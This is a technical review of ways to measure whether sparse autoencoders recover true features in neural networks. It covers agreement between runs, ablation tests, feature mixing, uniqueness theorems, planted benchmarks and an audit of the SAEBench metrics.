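No weak match passed in these settings. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second SAE had random directions. The clearest check used copies of each SAE that kept every direction but gave each feature another feature's encoder vector. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though all the matched cosines were exactly 1.

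Li also computed the error at the edited layer, before the later layers run. There it equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ the cosine between the activations, and r the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. With the most favourable r, the error is 1 − c²ρ², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 therefore fail at this layer even if they are active on exactly the same patches. A rule based on this formula wrongly predicted the outcome at the output for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the direction and encoder cosines.

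The formula is also fast. For DINOv2 at layer 6, it took 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers took about a second. But it can miss differences that arise in the later layers. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a fresh set of images. Two of the three settings edit layer 11 of 12, which leaves little computation between the edit and the output, so the formula may be less accurate for edits in early layers.

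Combining several features rarely turned a failed match into a passing one. Li fitted a weighted sum of the contributions of all the features in the second SAE to each feature in the first, and at most 11 of the weak matches passed in any setting. Simple splitting is therefore an unlikely explanation, because the contributions of the parts would add up to the original feature. But a rotation is still possible, because each weight rescales a whole contribution and cannot separate the two original features inside it. In the 45-degree example, with independent activations of equal variance, the best weighted sum still leaves an error of 0.5. Ablating both features together would have the same effect in either run, so a fair test of a shared subspace would ablate whole groups.

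The 12% for layer 6 may not be typical of SAEs either. Those SAEs had 552 active features per patch, far more than most researchers use, and the setting with the fewest active features had the highest pass rate.

In language models, SAEs can disagree about a feature's effect because the effect is measured at different tokens. Researchers usually ablate a feature at the token where it is most active, which can differ between SAEs. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs from the same initial weights with different training choices. On Gemma-2-2B, any two of them put a feature's highest activation on the same token only 13.9% of the time. Disagreement between SAEs about particular features made up 7.6% of the variance in measured effects when each SAE used its own tokens, and roughly none when all six used the same tokens. On a second model, that share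 fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. Li's test avoids this problem because it ablates each feature on every patch and compares the whole output.

### Choosing the measure for the claim

These kinds of agreement don't rise together. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training raised agreement between directions, while agreement in activations and effects lagged. A high PW-MCC therefore doesn't establish the other kinds of agreement. A workable rule is to report the measure that would fall if the claim didn't hold in another run.

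| Claim | What should agree between runs | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary contains this direction | Directions | Matched cosine |
| These features are present on this input | Sets of active features | Active-set overlap |
| This feature tracks a concept across inputs | Activations | Activation correlation for that feature |
| The network uses this region of the space, however one divides it up | Subspaces | Subspace overlap, next to that of random subspaces |
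| Removing this feature changes the output in this way | Effects | Output error, with both ablations at the same tokens |

Matched cosines are still a useful first screen. In Li's three settings, a weak match was good evidence of a different effect, but 11% to 41% of the strong matches also had different effects. Anyone who plans to edit a model with a feature can therefore use the cosines to discard candidates, but should still test the effects of the rest.

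## When agreement between runs is evidence of true features

Song and colleagues recommend PW-MCC as a substitute for GT-MCC, which nobody can compute for a real network. This works only if runs that agree have usually found the true features and runs that disagree have usually missed them. Geometry gives partial support to the claim about disagreement and none to the claim about agreement.

### What the angles imply

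If two runs each learn a direction within an angle t of the same true direction, the two learned directions lie within 2t of each other. A matched cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so at least one of the two must be 26 degrees or more from the true direction. In general, if the matched cosine is c, at least one of the two has a cosine of at most √((1 + c)/2) with the true direction.

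The same bound holds for whole dictionaries, provided that both contain exactly as many features as there are true ones. Matching each run to the truth also pairs the features of one run with those of the other, and PW-MCC uses the best possible pairing, so it can't be lower than the average cosine of these pairs. If both runs have a GT-MCC of g, then

PW-MCC ≥ 2g² − 1.

The bound still holds when averaged over features with different errors, because cos(t + t′) is a convex function of the two cosines. Two runs that each score 0.95 against the truth must therefore have an agreement of at least 0.805. If there were as many true features as learned ones, the agreement of 0.47 between standard SAEs on Pythia-160M would mean that at least one run in a pair had a GT-MCC of 0.86 or less. This limit is lenient, since even two runs with zero agreement could each have a GT-MCC of 0.71.

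Runs can agree closely and still all miss the true features. Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength. The data then contain only their sum, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use one active feature instead of two by learning the sum as a single direction. If every run does this, agreement is 1.0, but the learned direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with each true feature. More data of the same kind would not separate the two features.

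Agreement between runs is evidence that features are true only to the extent that wrong features would be less likely to recur than true ones, and some wrong features recur very reliably.

### Mistakes that every run repeats

Two features rarely occur in exactly the same inputs, but much weaker co-occurrence is enough to cause mixing if an SAE is limited to too few features per input. Suppose a and b are perpendicular features of strength 1. Half of all inputs contain both, 40% contain only a, and 10% contain only b. Inputs contain 1.5 features on average, but the SAE, which has no bias term, can use only one per input.

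With the true dictionary, the SAE has to leave out a or b whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.5. Now tilt the second direction from b towards a by an angle φ, and use it for every input that contains b. The error becomes

0.5(1 − sin 2φ) + 0.1 sin²φ.

A small tilt reduces the error in proportion to φ and increases it only in proportion to φ², so some tilt always lowers the error overall. The error is lowest, at about 0.05, when φ is 42 degrees. Every well-trained run would learn a exactly and replace b with a direction 42 degrees from b. PW-MCC would be 1.0 and GT-MCC would be 0.87.

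Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same behaviour in trained SAEs. They generated data from five perpendicular features, with an average of two active per input. One feature was correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE that used an average of two features per input recovered all five. When they lowered this average to 1.8, the learned versions of the four features each absorbed part of the fifth, even though training had started from the true dictionary. When the correlations were negative, each absorbed a negative part of it.

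In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, a limit of 5 corrupted every learned feature, while a limit of 18 left many of them correct. At the limit of 5, the corrupted dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it regardless of the starting point. The correlations in the data determine which features mix, and they are the same in every run, so a new seed is unlikely to expose the problem.

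Correcting the limit late in training may not fix features that were learned wrong. When the researchers started the limit at 2 and gradually raised it to the correct value of 11, many features stayed wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 worked.

Mixed features share components, so they also lie closer together, and a single run is enough to test for them. The researchers average the absolute cosine over all pairs of directions within one dictionary. In the synthetic model, this average was lowest at the true number of active features. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once fewer than about 200 features were active, and accuracy at detecting concepts peaked near the same point. One of the curves was almost flat over a wide range, so the researchers recommend the test mainly for ruling out limits on the number of active features that are too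 low. Many published SAEs, including some for large models, use fewer than 100 active features.

This makes it risky to tune an SAE for agreement, as Song and colleagues did when they chose k = 20 for Pythia-160M. That model is much smaller than the others and may need fewer active features, so 20 isn't necessarily too low. But PW-MCC could be high at k = 20 because all the runs learned the same mixtures. Mixing might also help explain why Lim and colleagues found that features were more stable in crowded parts of a dictionary, although closely related concepts could cause crowding too.

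Song and colleagues argue that agreement can guide the choice of k, because it should fall when too many or too few features are active. In their synthetic test with 40 features, eight of them active, GT-MCC peaked at k = 8 and fell faster below that value than above it. But the data had only eight dimensions, so any eight independent directions could reproduce any input exactly if negative activations were allowed. The test therefore provides little evidence about data that are sparse relative to their dimension, such as a language model's internal states.

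### Errors built into the objective

Even with a suitable sparsity setting, the training objective favours some kinds of features over others. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary must meet when training penalises total activation. One condition is that no feature may be active only when another is active. A dictionary with both a "dog" feature and a "Labrador" feature breaks this condition, because every Labrador is a dog.

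Describing a Labrador as "dog" plus "Labrador", with two perpendicular directions of strength 1, adds 2 to the activation penalty. A single direction that combines them adds √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a combined "Labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that is inactive for Labradors. Two runs could agree perfectly on a feature for "dogs other than Labradors" even if the network has no such variable.

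Dorrell tested the rule on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on text like the SAE's training data, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The features therefore fit the objective on one distribution of text, and two runs trained on the same text may agree partly because they share it.

Runs can also agree on the wrong activations, even if their directions are right. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two true features point in exactly opposite directions. When they are active at 1.0 and 0.8, they nearly cancel, and the optimal SAE in the paper's model assigns them activations of 0.2 and 0. Every run that reached this optimum would produce the same wrong activations. The paper proves full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost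 never contains more than one feature.

### The theorem behind the claim

Song and colleagues base their theoretical case for TopK SAEs on a result by Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*. It requires a true dictionary A that meets the spark condition. For any two codes f and f′ with at most k active features each,

Af = Af′ implies f = f′.

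This condition means that no input has two different codes with at most k nonzero entries. Two such codes differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition is equivalent to every set of 2k directions being linearly independent. The four directions in a plane that gave two codes for (3, 3) fail this condition at k = 2, because a plane has at most two linearly independent directions.

The theorem applies when the data are exact combinations of at most k true features and the samples are varied enough. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces each sample exactly from at most k of its features must then match the true features, up to order and scale.

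For example, when k = 1, each true direction appears alone in some sample, so the rival dictionary must reproduce it with a single direction. One rival direction can't reproduce two true ones, because those two would then be parallel and violate the spark condition. The rival directions are therefore the true ones, reordered and rescaled.

For larger k, the proof uses many samples from each combination of k true features. The rival dictionary has only C(d, k) possible combinations, the number of ways to choose k features from d. Given k·C(d, k) samples from one true combination, at least k of them must therefore use the same combination in the rival dictionary. Those k samples span the same k-dimensional subspace in both dictionaries. A lemma then recovers the individual directions from the intersections of these subspaces.

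There are C(d, k) true combinations, so the total is k·C(d, k)² samples. Hillar and Sommer also give a smaller count for randomly drawn samples. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that covering d well-chosen combinations is enough.

| Result | Sufficient number of samples | d = 16, k = 3 | d = 16,384, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
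| Hillar and Sommer, constructed samples | k·C(d, k)² | 940,800 | About 10²⁴³ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, constructed samples | d(k − 1)·C(d, k) + d | 17,936 | About 10¹²⁶ |
| Hillar and Sommer, k + 1 random samples per combination | (k + 1)·C(d, k) | 2,240 | About 10¹²² |

Song and colleagues quote the largest count, which gives 940,800 samples for d = 16 and k = 3, but they test the theory at those values with 50,000, about a nineteenth as many. The test is still sound because these counts are sufficient and may be far more than necessary. If the combinations are also drawn at random, Hillar and Sommer's theorem guarantees a unique answer from 50,000 samples with over 95% probability.

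A real SAE's training data falls so far short of what these theorems require that a better count would not close the gap. Training on 500 million tokens provides 5 × 10⁸ samples, and most combinations of 40 concepts never occur in any text. Recovery may still be possible with far less data than the theorems require, but they don't justify expecting it.

The requirement of zero reconstruction error is easier to relax. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if every sample's reconstruction error is at most some small ε, the error in the directions is at most ε times a constant that depends on the dictionary. But SAE training minimises the average error, so some inputs can still have large errors.

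Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the theorem's conditions. They prove that the learned dictionary satisfies the spark condition if decoding any sparse code and then encoding the result returns the original code. To show that this holds, they assume zero error and that every k-sparse code occurs for some training input. No finite dataset can meet the second assumption, because there are infinitely many codes, and they treat diverse data as an approximation.

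If all the conditions held, any run with zero error would recover the true dictionary, so a second run would be unnecessary. If two such runs disagreed, at least one condition must have failed, but agreement wouldn't show that all of them held. Nelson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for other kinds of models. In their theorem, concluding that consistent representations are the true ones requires perfect reconstruction and an extra assumption about how the true factors generate the data.

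### Tests with a known dictionary

Song and colleagues also compared PW-MCC with GT-MCC directly, on synthetic data with 50,000 samples. The table shows their results for TopK SAEs.

| Setting | True features | Learned features | Active per input | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Surplus features | 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few features | 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

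With equal numbers, PW-MCC and GT-MCC also rose together during training. PW-MCC was not clearly above GT-MCC in any setting, and Song and colleagues describe it as a practical lower bound on recovery.

The tests did not include correlated features or a k that is too low, the conditions most likely to break that bound. Both cause runs to share mistakes, as in the example with a PW-MCC of 1.0 and a GT-MCC of 0.87. In the tests, the active features were chosen at random for each sample, so no features tended to occur together, and k always had its true value.

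One of their follow-up experiments did introduce co-occurrence. They kept 800 true features and 80 learned ones in 20 dimensions, but divided the true features into clusters and drew all eight active features of each sample from one cluster. As the number of clusters rose from 1 to 100, agreement between runs (PW-MCC) rose from 0.621 to 0.665, while recovery of the true features (GT-MCC) stayed at about 0.74.

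With 100 clusters, each cluster contains exactly eight features, so these always occur together. Their strengths are independent and Gaussian, so any rotation within the cluster fits the data equally well, as with Gaussian voices. No method could identify the individual features, yet GT-MCC was 0.746, about the same as the 0.742 for a single cluster.

A score of about 0.74 in this setting is poor evidence of recovery, because chance accounts for most of it. A random direction in 20 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 others. Two random dictionaries of only 80 directions would score roughly 0.5, so the low scores for SAEs with too few features are weak evidence that PW-MCC tracks GT-MCC.

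### Surplus features and poor agreement

Runs can agree poorly even when they recover the true features well, if the SAE has more features than there are true ones. Song and colleagues write that a low PW-MCC suggests an SAE is unlikely to converge to a true set of features, but their SAE with 160 features recovered the 80 true ones almost perfectly and had a PW-MCC of only 0.77. If the numbers of learned and true features were equal, recovery this good would geometrically require a PW-MCC of at least 0.805.

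GT-MCC averages over only the 80 learned features that best match the truth, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. Those 80 features guarantee a PW-MCC of only about 0.40. If an SAE on Pythia-160M found every true feature exactly and filled the other half of its dictionary with random directions, its GT-MCC would be 1.0, but its PW-MCC would be misleadingly low, at about 0.57.

Song and colleagues explain the 0.77 by "selection ambiguity". When an SAE has more capacity than it needs, it learns several approximate copies of a true feature, and different runs learn different copies. In a similar test with 40 true features and 160 learned ones, learned features ranked well below the 40th still closely matched true features, which supports this explanation.

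For real networks, they expect the opposite problem, because a language model probably has far more concepts than an SAE has features. Even an SAE with too few features overall can have more than it needs for some concepts. In their synthetic data with common and rare clusters, the number of learned features per cluster grew faster than the cluster's frequency, roughly as its power of 1.4, so the most common clusters could receive more features than they needed.

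But this is hard to reconcile with their explanation that common features recur more reliably because common concepts have enough learned features, or more than enough. In their own test, surplus features lowered agreement. On Pythia-160M, the most common features agreed best across runs, so ambiguity among surplus copies is unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement there.

Surplus features matter less if a researcher looks at the cosine similarity of each matched pair. In the extreme case, half the similarities would be 1.0 and half about 0.15, so the true features would be easy to pick out. The researcher can also train a narrower SAE. If the extra features were only copies or filler, removing them should raise agreement without making reconstruction much worse.

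Garfinkle and Hillar prove that some true features must still appear in a dictionary that is too large. But when k is above 1, the guarantee covers at least one fewer true feature for every surplus feature, even in the most favourable case. With 80 true features and 160 learned ones, it covers none of the true features, so the 0.95 in the experiment is much better than the theorem guarantees.

### A theory of atomic features

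Instead of starting from agreement, Peng and colleagues start from a postulate about the network and work out what kinds of agreement it predicts. They assume that the weighted sum of directions that SAEs search for is exact for every input, with M features in all and no more than K of them active at once. They call these atomic features. The matrix A of their directions must also satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

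for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This is a stronger version of the spark condition, since it keeps sets of 2K directions from being even nearly dependent.

Their uniqueness theorem covers rival dictionaries with a different number of features or a different sparsity. No rival can reproduce every representation exactly with fewer than K active features per input, and a rival with a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K on some inputs. The theorem assumes that every combination of K features occurs among the possible inputs, in sufficiently varied strengths. Peng and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

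The paper illustrates the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and is tempted to invent the word "sidewalktree", which would save a word each time. But to describe a tree alone, the person would need "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is as many words as "tree" and "sidewalk" and less useful. The argument depends on being allowed two words. If only one is allowed, as in the example with a and b, the combined word is the better choice.

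Real SAEs are probably much smaller than M and reconstruct the data only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atomic feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. A dictionary of m features whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers feature i whenever

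pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features.

This implies that many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, and the 70% survival rate in SAEs with about 4,000 features supports that prediction. That rate counts directions with a cosine of at least 0.7. When the researchers compared activations instead, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4% for the two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

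The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on several collections, including one based on Wikipedia and one without Wikipedia. When they compared pairs of SAEs, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one had a match in the other. For PCA axes, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. When the researchers counted only pairs in which neither direction had another possible match, the SAE range was almost the same, at 25–57%.

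### What these tests could refute

There would be strong reason to doubt the theory if SAEs of different sizes had shared almost no features, or if SAEs trained on different texts had agreed no better than PCA does. The overlap between SAEs trained on different texts is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, because a mixture of features caused by correlations found only in one collection of texts should not appear in an SAE trained on another.

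However, the predictions are too imprecise for a strict test. The constant C is unknown, so the theorem doesn't determine how many features should persist, and 20% persistence would also have been compatible with it. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles it. Simulated SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so Peng and colleagues suspect that a stronger theorem is possible.

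PCA is also a weak baseline, because its axes follow the overall variation in the data and so shift when the mix of topics changes. A better comparison would be with another flexible method that isn't expected to find true features, or with SAEs trained on activations from an untrained network.

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 accepts many mixed features as matches. In one 2,048-feature SAE, the feature for words starting with "ab" combined about 0.85 of the "ab" direction from the largest SAE with 0.36 of the direction for "a". With a cosine similarity of about 0.85, it would count as a match for the purer "ab" feature. Although the directions persisted, the activations changed considerably. The general "a" feature was active on only 24% of "ab" words because the combined feature activated on the rest instead.

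Peng and colleagues attribute such mixtures to SAEs having too few features or too few active at once, and expect the mixtures to separate as both numbers grow. In support, they report that the typical cosine between features for different prefixes fell from 0.144 in a 32,768-feature SAE to 0.008 in the largest one. But the number of active features also doubled, from 64 to 128, so the drop may be due to either the larger SAE or the extra active features. When the smaller SAEs had as many active features as the largest ones, the temporary loss of the broad "a" feature disappeared, which points to sparsity. This fits the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

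Dorrell's analysis instead implies that a large enough SAE dictionary keeps splitting features until a single one can describe each input, and that broad features never return. The disagreement comes from what training penalises. A penalty on total activation always rewards combining "dog" and "Labrador" into one direction, while a fixed limit of K active features doesn't, as long as the input fits within the limit. The theory of atomic features therefore predicts that broad features will return in SAEs with a suitable fixed limit, and their failure to return in SAEs with an activation penalty would not refute it.

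There are several assumptions that these tests cannot check. The postulate requires exact sums of at most K active features, and nobody knows K for a real model. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models and suggest testing the internal states of language models next. The recovery principle also requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, which excludes pairs that always appear together. If two concepts co-occur in nearly all human writing, SAEs of any size, trained on any collection of texts, could learn the same mixture of the two, and that mixture would pass both tests.

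## Testing the measures where part of the answer is known

Comparing SAEs with one another won't expose a mistake that they all share. Researchers can still find out how easily a measure can mislead them by calibrating it on data whose features they know. They train good and bad dictionaries, score each one both against the known features and with the measure that doesn't need them, and compare the two rankings. A rank correlation near 1 means that the measure puts the dictionaries in the right order, at least on those data. Song and colleagues did something similar for PW-MCC, but on small synthetic datasets.

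An experimenter can get known features by generating data from a chosen dictionary, or by labeling concepts in text and looking for them inside a real network.

### A planted dictionary of 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a standard planted dataset to replace the small ones that SAE papers tend to make on their own. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, the size of Pythia-160M's internal states. The feature directions start out random, and an optimiser then pushes them slightly apart, leaving each with a cosine of about 0.15 to its nearest neighbour.

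To produce an input, the generator draws a normally distributed number gᵢ for each feature and switches the feature on if

gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Feature i is then active with probability pᵢ, which falls from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. The gᵢ depend partly on 25 shared factors, so the features are correlated.

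The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features in a hierarchy of 128 trees, where every parent has four children and each tree has three levels below its root. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Two children of the same parent are never active together. Active features have strengths of around 4 to 5, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Each input is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset. On average, about 34 features are active per input.

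Most of the dependence between features comes from the hierarchy. With the published settings, the typical correlation between two of the gᵢ works out to about 0.05, and even the strongest setting the researchers tried gives less than 0.1. The dataset is therefore a weak test of what happens when two concepts usually occur together, unless one is the parent of the other.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE. They compare the result with the truth in three ways:

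- GT-MCC averages the matched cosines over the SAE's 4,096 features, so the 12,288 true features that don't fit do not lower it.
- Uniqueness finds the closest true feature for every learned one and divides the number of different true features found by 4,096. Duplicates lower it.
- F1 treats each learned feature as a detector for its closest true feature. It combines precision (how often the detector is right when active) with recall (how many of the true feature's appearances it catches).

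A random dictionary would score about 0.15 on GT-MCC but about 0.88 on uniqueness, because 4,096 random picks from 16,384 features rarely coincide. High uniqueness therefore means little unless GT-MCC is also high.

### The best reconstruction came from one of the worst dictionaries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, with 15 to 45 active features per input and five seeds for each setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and F1 but reconstructed the input poorly. These SAEs contain nested dictionaries, so the first 128 features, the first 512 and the first 2,048 must each reconstruct the input without the rest. MP-SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, ranked first by explained variance but did badly on both GT-MCC and F1.

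The researchers then varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, from 256 to 1,536. Using fewer dimensions crowds the features together. This lowered the explained variance of the other SAE types but raised it for MP-SAEs, although the MP-SAEs' GT-MCC and F1 fell. When feature directions overlap more, a flexible encoder has more ways to reconstruct an input from the wrong features.

The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised classifiers trained on the same inputs reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Allowing an SAE more active features raised its recall and lowered its precision. Making the strengths of the true features more variable raised GT-MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE, another case where the score for directions improved while the score for activations got worse.

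Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, since the data fit the sparse-sum hypothesis exactly. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the SAEs had a quarter as many features as the data, and training on squared error rewards mixing features in that situation. The researchers acknowledge this and regard it as part of the problem a good SAE has to solve. The result doesn't show how the same SAEs would do with enough features.

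A second group got a different ranking from the same planted data. Korznikov and colleagues scored four types of SAE by finding the most similar learned direction for each true feature and averaging the cosines:

| SAE type | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first in the original study. The two studies used different scores, but the width of the SAEs probably matters more. A perfect dictionary of 4,096 features would average only about 0.35 over all 16,384 true features, because three quarters of them would have only a chance match. TopK's 0.825 is far above that, so Korznikov and colleagues must have used much wider SAEs or averaged over fewer true features. Matryoshka training may help narrow SAEs but hurt wide ones.

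### How the wrong directions can reconstruct the data

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment under conditions that favored the SAEs. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, which were active independently, 20 at a time on average. They gave the SAEs the same number of features and the correct sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK found three out of 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a success, while TopK found 99.9%. When some features were thousands of times more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7–9%. In both cases, those three explained between 67% and 73% of the variance, which most researchers would consider reasonable.

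A short calculation shows how little 67% means here. Take a dictionary of 3,200 random directions that has nothing to do with the true one. For any input, some of these directions will point roughly the right way by accident, and the 20 best have an average cosine of about 0.28 with the input. Added together, their shared lean towards the input builds up while the rest of each direction partly cancels out. If k directions have an average cosine of c with the input, their sum can explain a share of about

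kc² / (1 + (k − 1)c²).

For k = 20 and c = 0.28, this is 0.63. A simple encoder can achieve it by taking the dot product of the input with every direction, keeping the 20 largest and rescaling the sum.

The formula also predicts explained variance well on real networks. For SAEs with frozen, evenly spread random directions and 160 active features, it predicts 0.41 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.30 on Llama-3-8B. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.40 to 0.43 on Gemma and 0.27 on Llama with BatchTopK. Explained variance should therefore be compared with a chance level, just as MCC should. In the 100-dimensional experiment, chance accounted for most of the failing SAEs' score.

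The second version has another explanation. With the frequencies used there, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. An SAE that learns only those has most of what it needs for a low average error, so there's little pressure to find the rest.

The reason for TopK's success is less clear. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit that holds only on average. They also call the success an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma-2-2B their frozen baselines did about as well as trained TopK SAEs at probing, editing and interpretability. But if these scores can't certify recovery, as they argue, the scores can't rule it out either, so it is still unknown whether TopK recovers more features in a real network.

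### Concepts that people have labelled

Unlike tests on planted data, the test by Mueller and colleagues includes a neural network. It uses their generated sentences, which are labeled for four known concepts. They treat each value of a concept, such as "positive sentiment", as a yes/no variable and pick the SAE feature that correlates with it most strongly across 382,459 training sentences. In some versions of this training set, they deliberately make two of the values strongly correlated. They then compute MCC for the chosen features on 1,007 different sentences, in which the concepts vary independently.

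Changing the dataset exposes mixtures that an ordinary MCC would miss. Suppose positive sentiment and science are correlated at 0.9 in the training sentences, and an SAE has learned only an equal blend of the two. On those sentences, the blend has a correlation of 0.97 with each concept, which looks like almost perfect recovery. On the test sentences, the correlation drops to 0.71. However, the method lets one feature stand for several labels, so the blend would still count as a partial success for each concept.

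Supervised classifiers provide a ceiling against which to compare the SAEs. On both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, each classifier identified its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others, so the networks' internal states contain the four concepts in a form that a linear method can separate. The classifiers' MCC was well above that of every SAE until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9, so below that level the shortfall came from the SAEs rather than the networks.

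### What steering reveals

These SAE features had high DCI disentanglement scores, but activating one often affected unrelated concepts too. To measure how much, Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for a concept to five times its highest normal activation, then used classifiers on the last layer to measure how far the evidence for every concept moved. A feature's selectivity is

|effect on its own concept| / Σ |effects on the values of the other concepts|.

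The table gives average selectivity for SAEs trained on data in which the concepts were almost uncorrelated. The last row is for the SAE variant trained on differences between pairs of internal states.

| SAE type | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Each concept is compared with seven to nine values of other concepts, so a feature that moved everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The ReLU features were only about twice as selective as that. The TopK features on Pythia were much more selective, with an intended effect nearly as large as all the side effects combined. Mueller and colleagues' description of widespread entanglement fits most of the table, but TopK on Pythia is a partial exception.

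Interactions between features don't explain the side effects. When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Each feature had its own side effects. Choosing features by their influence on the classifier's output instead of their correlation with the label made the effects larger and, if anything, slightly less selective.

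A high DCI score therefore doesn't imply that edits will be clean. Side effects in normal use are harder to estimate, because five times the maximum activation is far outside the network's usual range, and a smaller edit might have fewer of them. The SAEs trained on differences also worked on the last layer while the others worked on a middle one, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable.

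### An audit of the standard benchmark

Most papers that propose a new SAE compare it with older ones on SAEBench, a collection of tests that need no true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, put six of these tests through three checks. Four of the six concern probing (in two versions), explanations written by a language model, and edits to single facts. The other two involve removing features:

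- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set where all the doctors are men. The evaluator switches off the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a separate classifier for each of several professions. The evaluator switches off the N features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more it suffers than the others.

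The first check ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference in the scores is noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.9s for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging three scores for each SAE lowers this threshold to about 2.3s by Chanin's formula, although the paper's text gives 1.6s.

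For the second check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, wrote planted versions of the tests and correlated the results with GT-MCC. The tests based on explanations and factual edits need real language, so this check could not include them. The third check followed four SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B, on the reasoning that a useful score should generally improve as training proceeds.

| Test | Score on a real SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with GT-MCC | During training |
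|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 | Rises |
| Explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable | Rises |
| Factual edits | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable | Rises |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 | Falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | Rises |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 | Falls |

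At its standard setting of ten features, TPP is so noisy that the smallest difference it can reliably detect is larger than the score itself. SCR does better at its standard setting, but it ranked a perfect dictionary made from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features, SCR tended to give better SAEs worse scores. Chanin advises against using either test.

The paper doesn't fully explain these failures, but the fixed number of removals is a likely cause. In a perfect dictionary, one or two features carry the unwanted attribute. A test that removes ten features must then also remove eight or nine unrelated ones, which can damage the classifier. An SAE that spreads the attribute over ten features loses no unrelated ones and can score higher. This would also make scores fall during training if each concept gradually became concentrated in fewer features.

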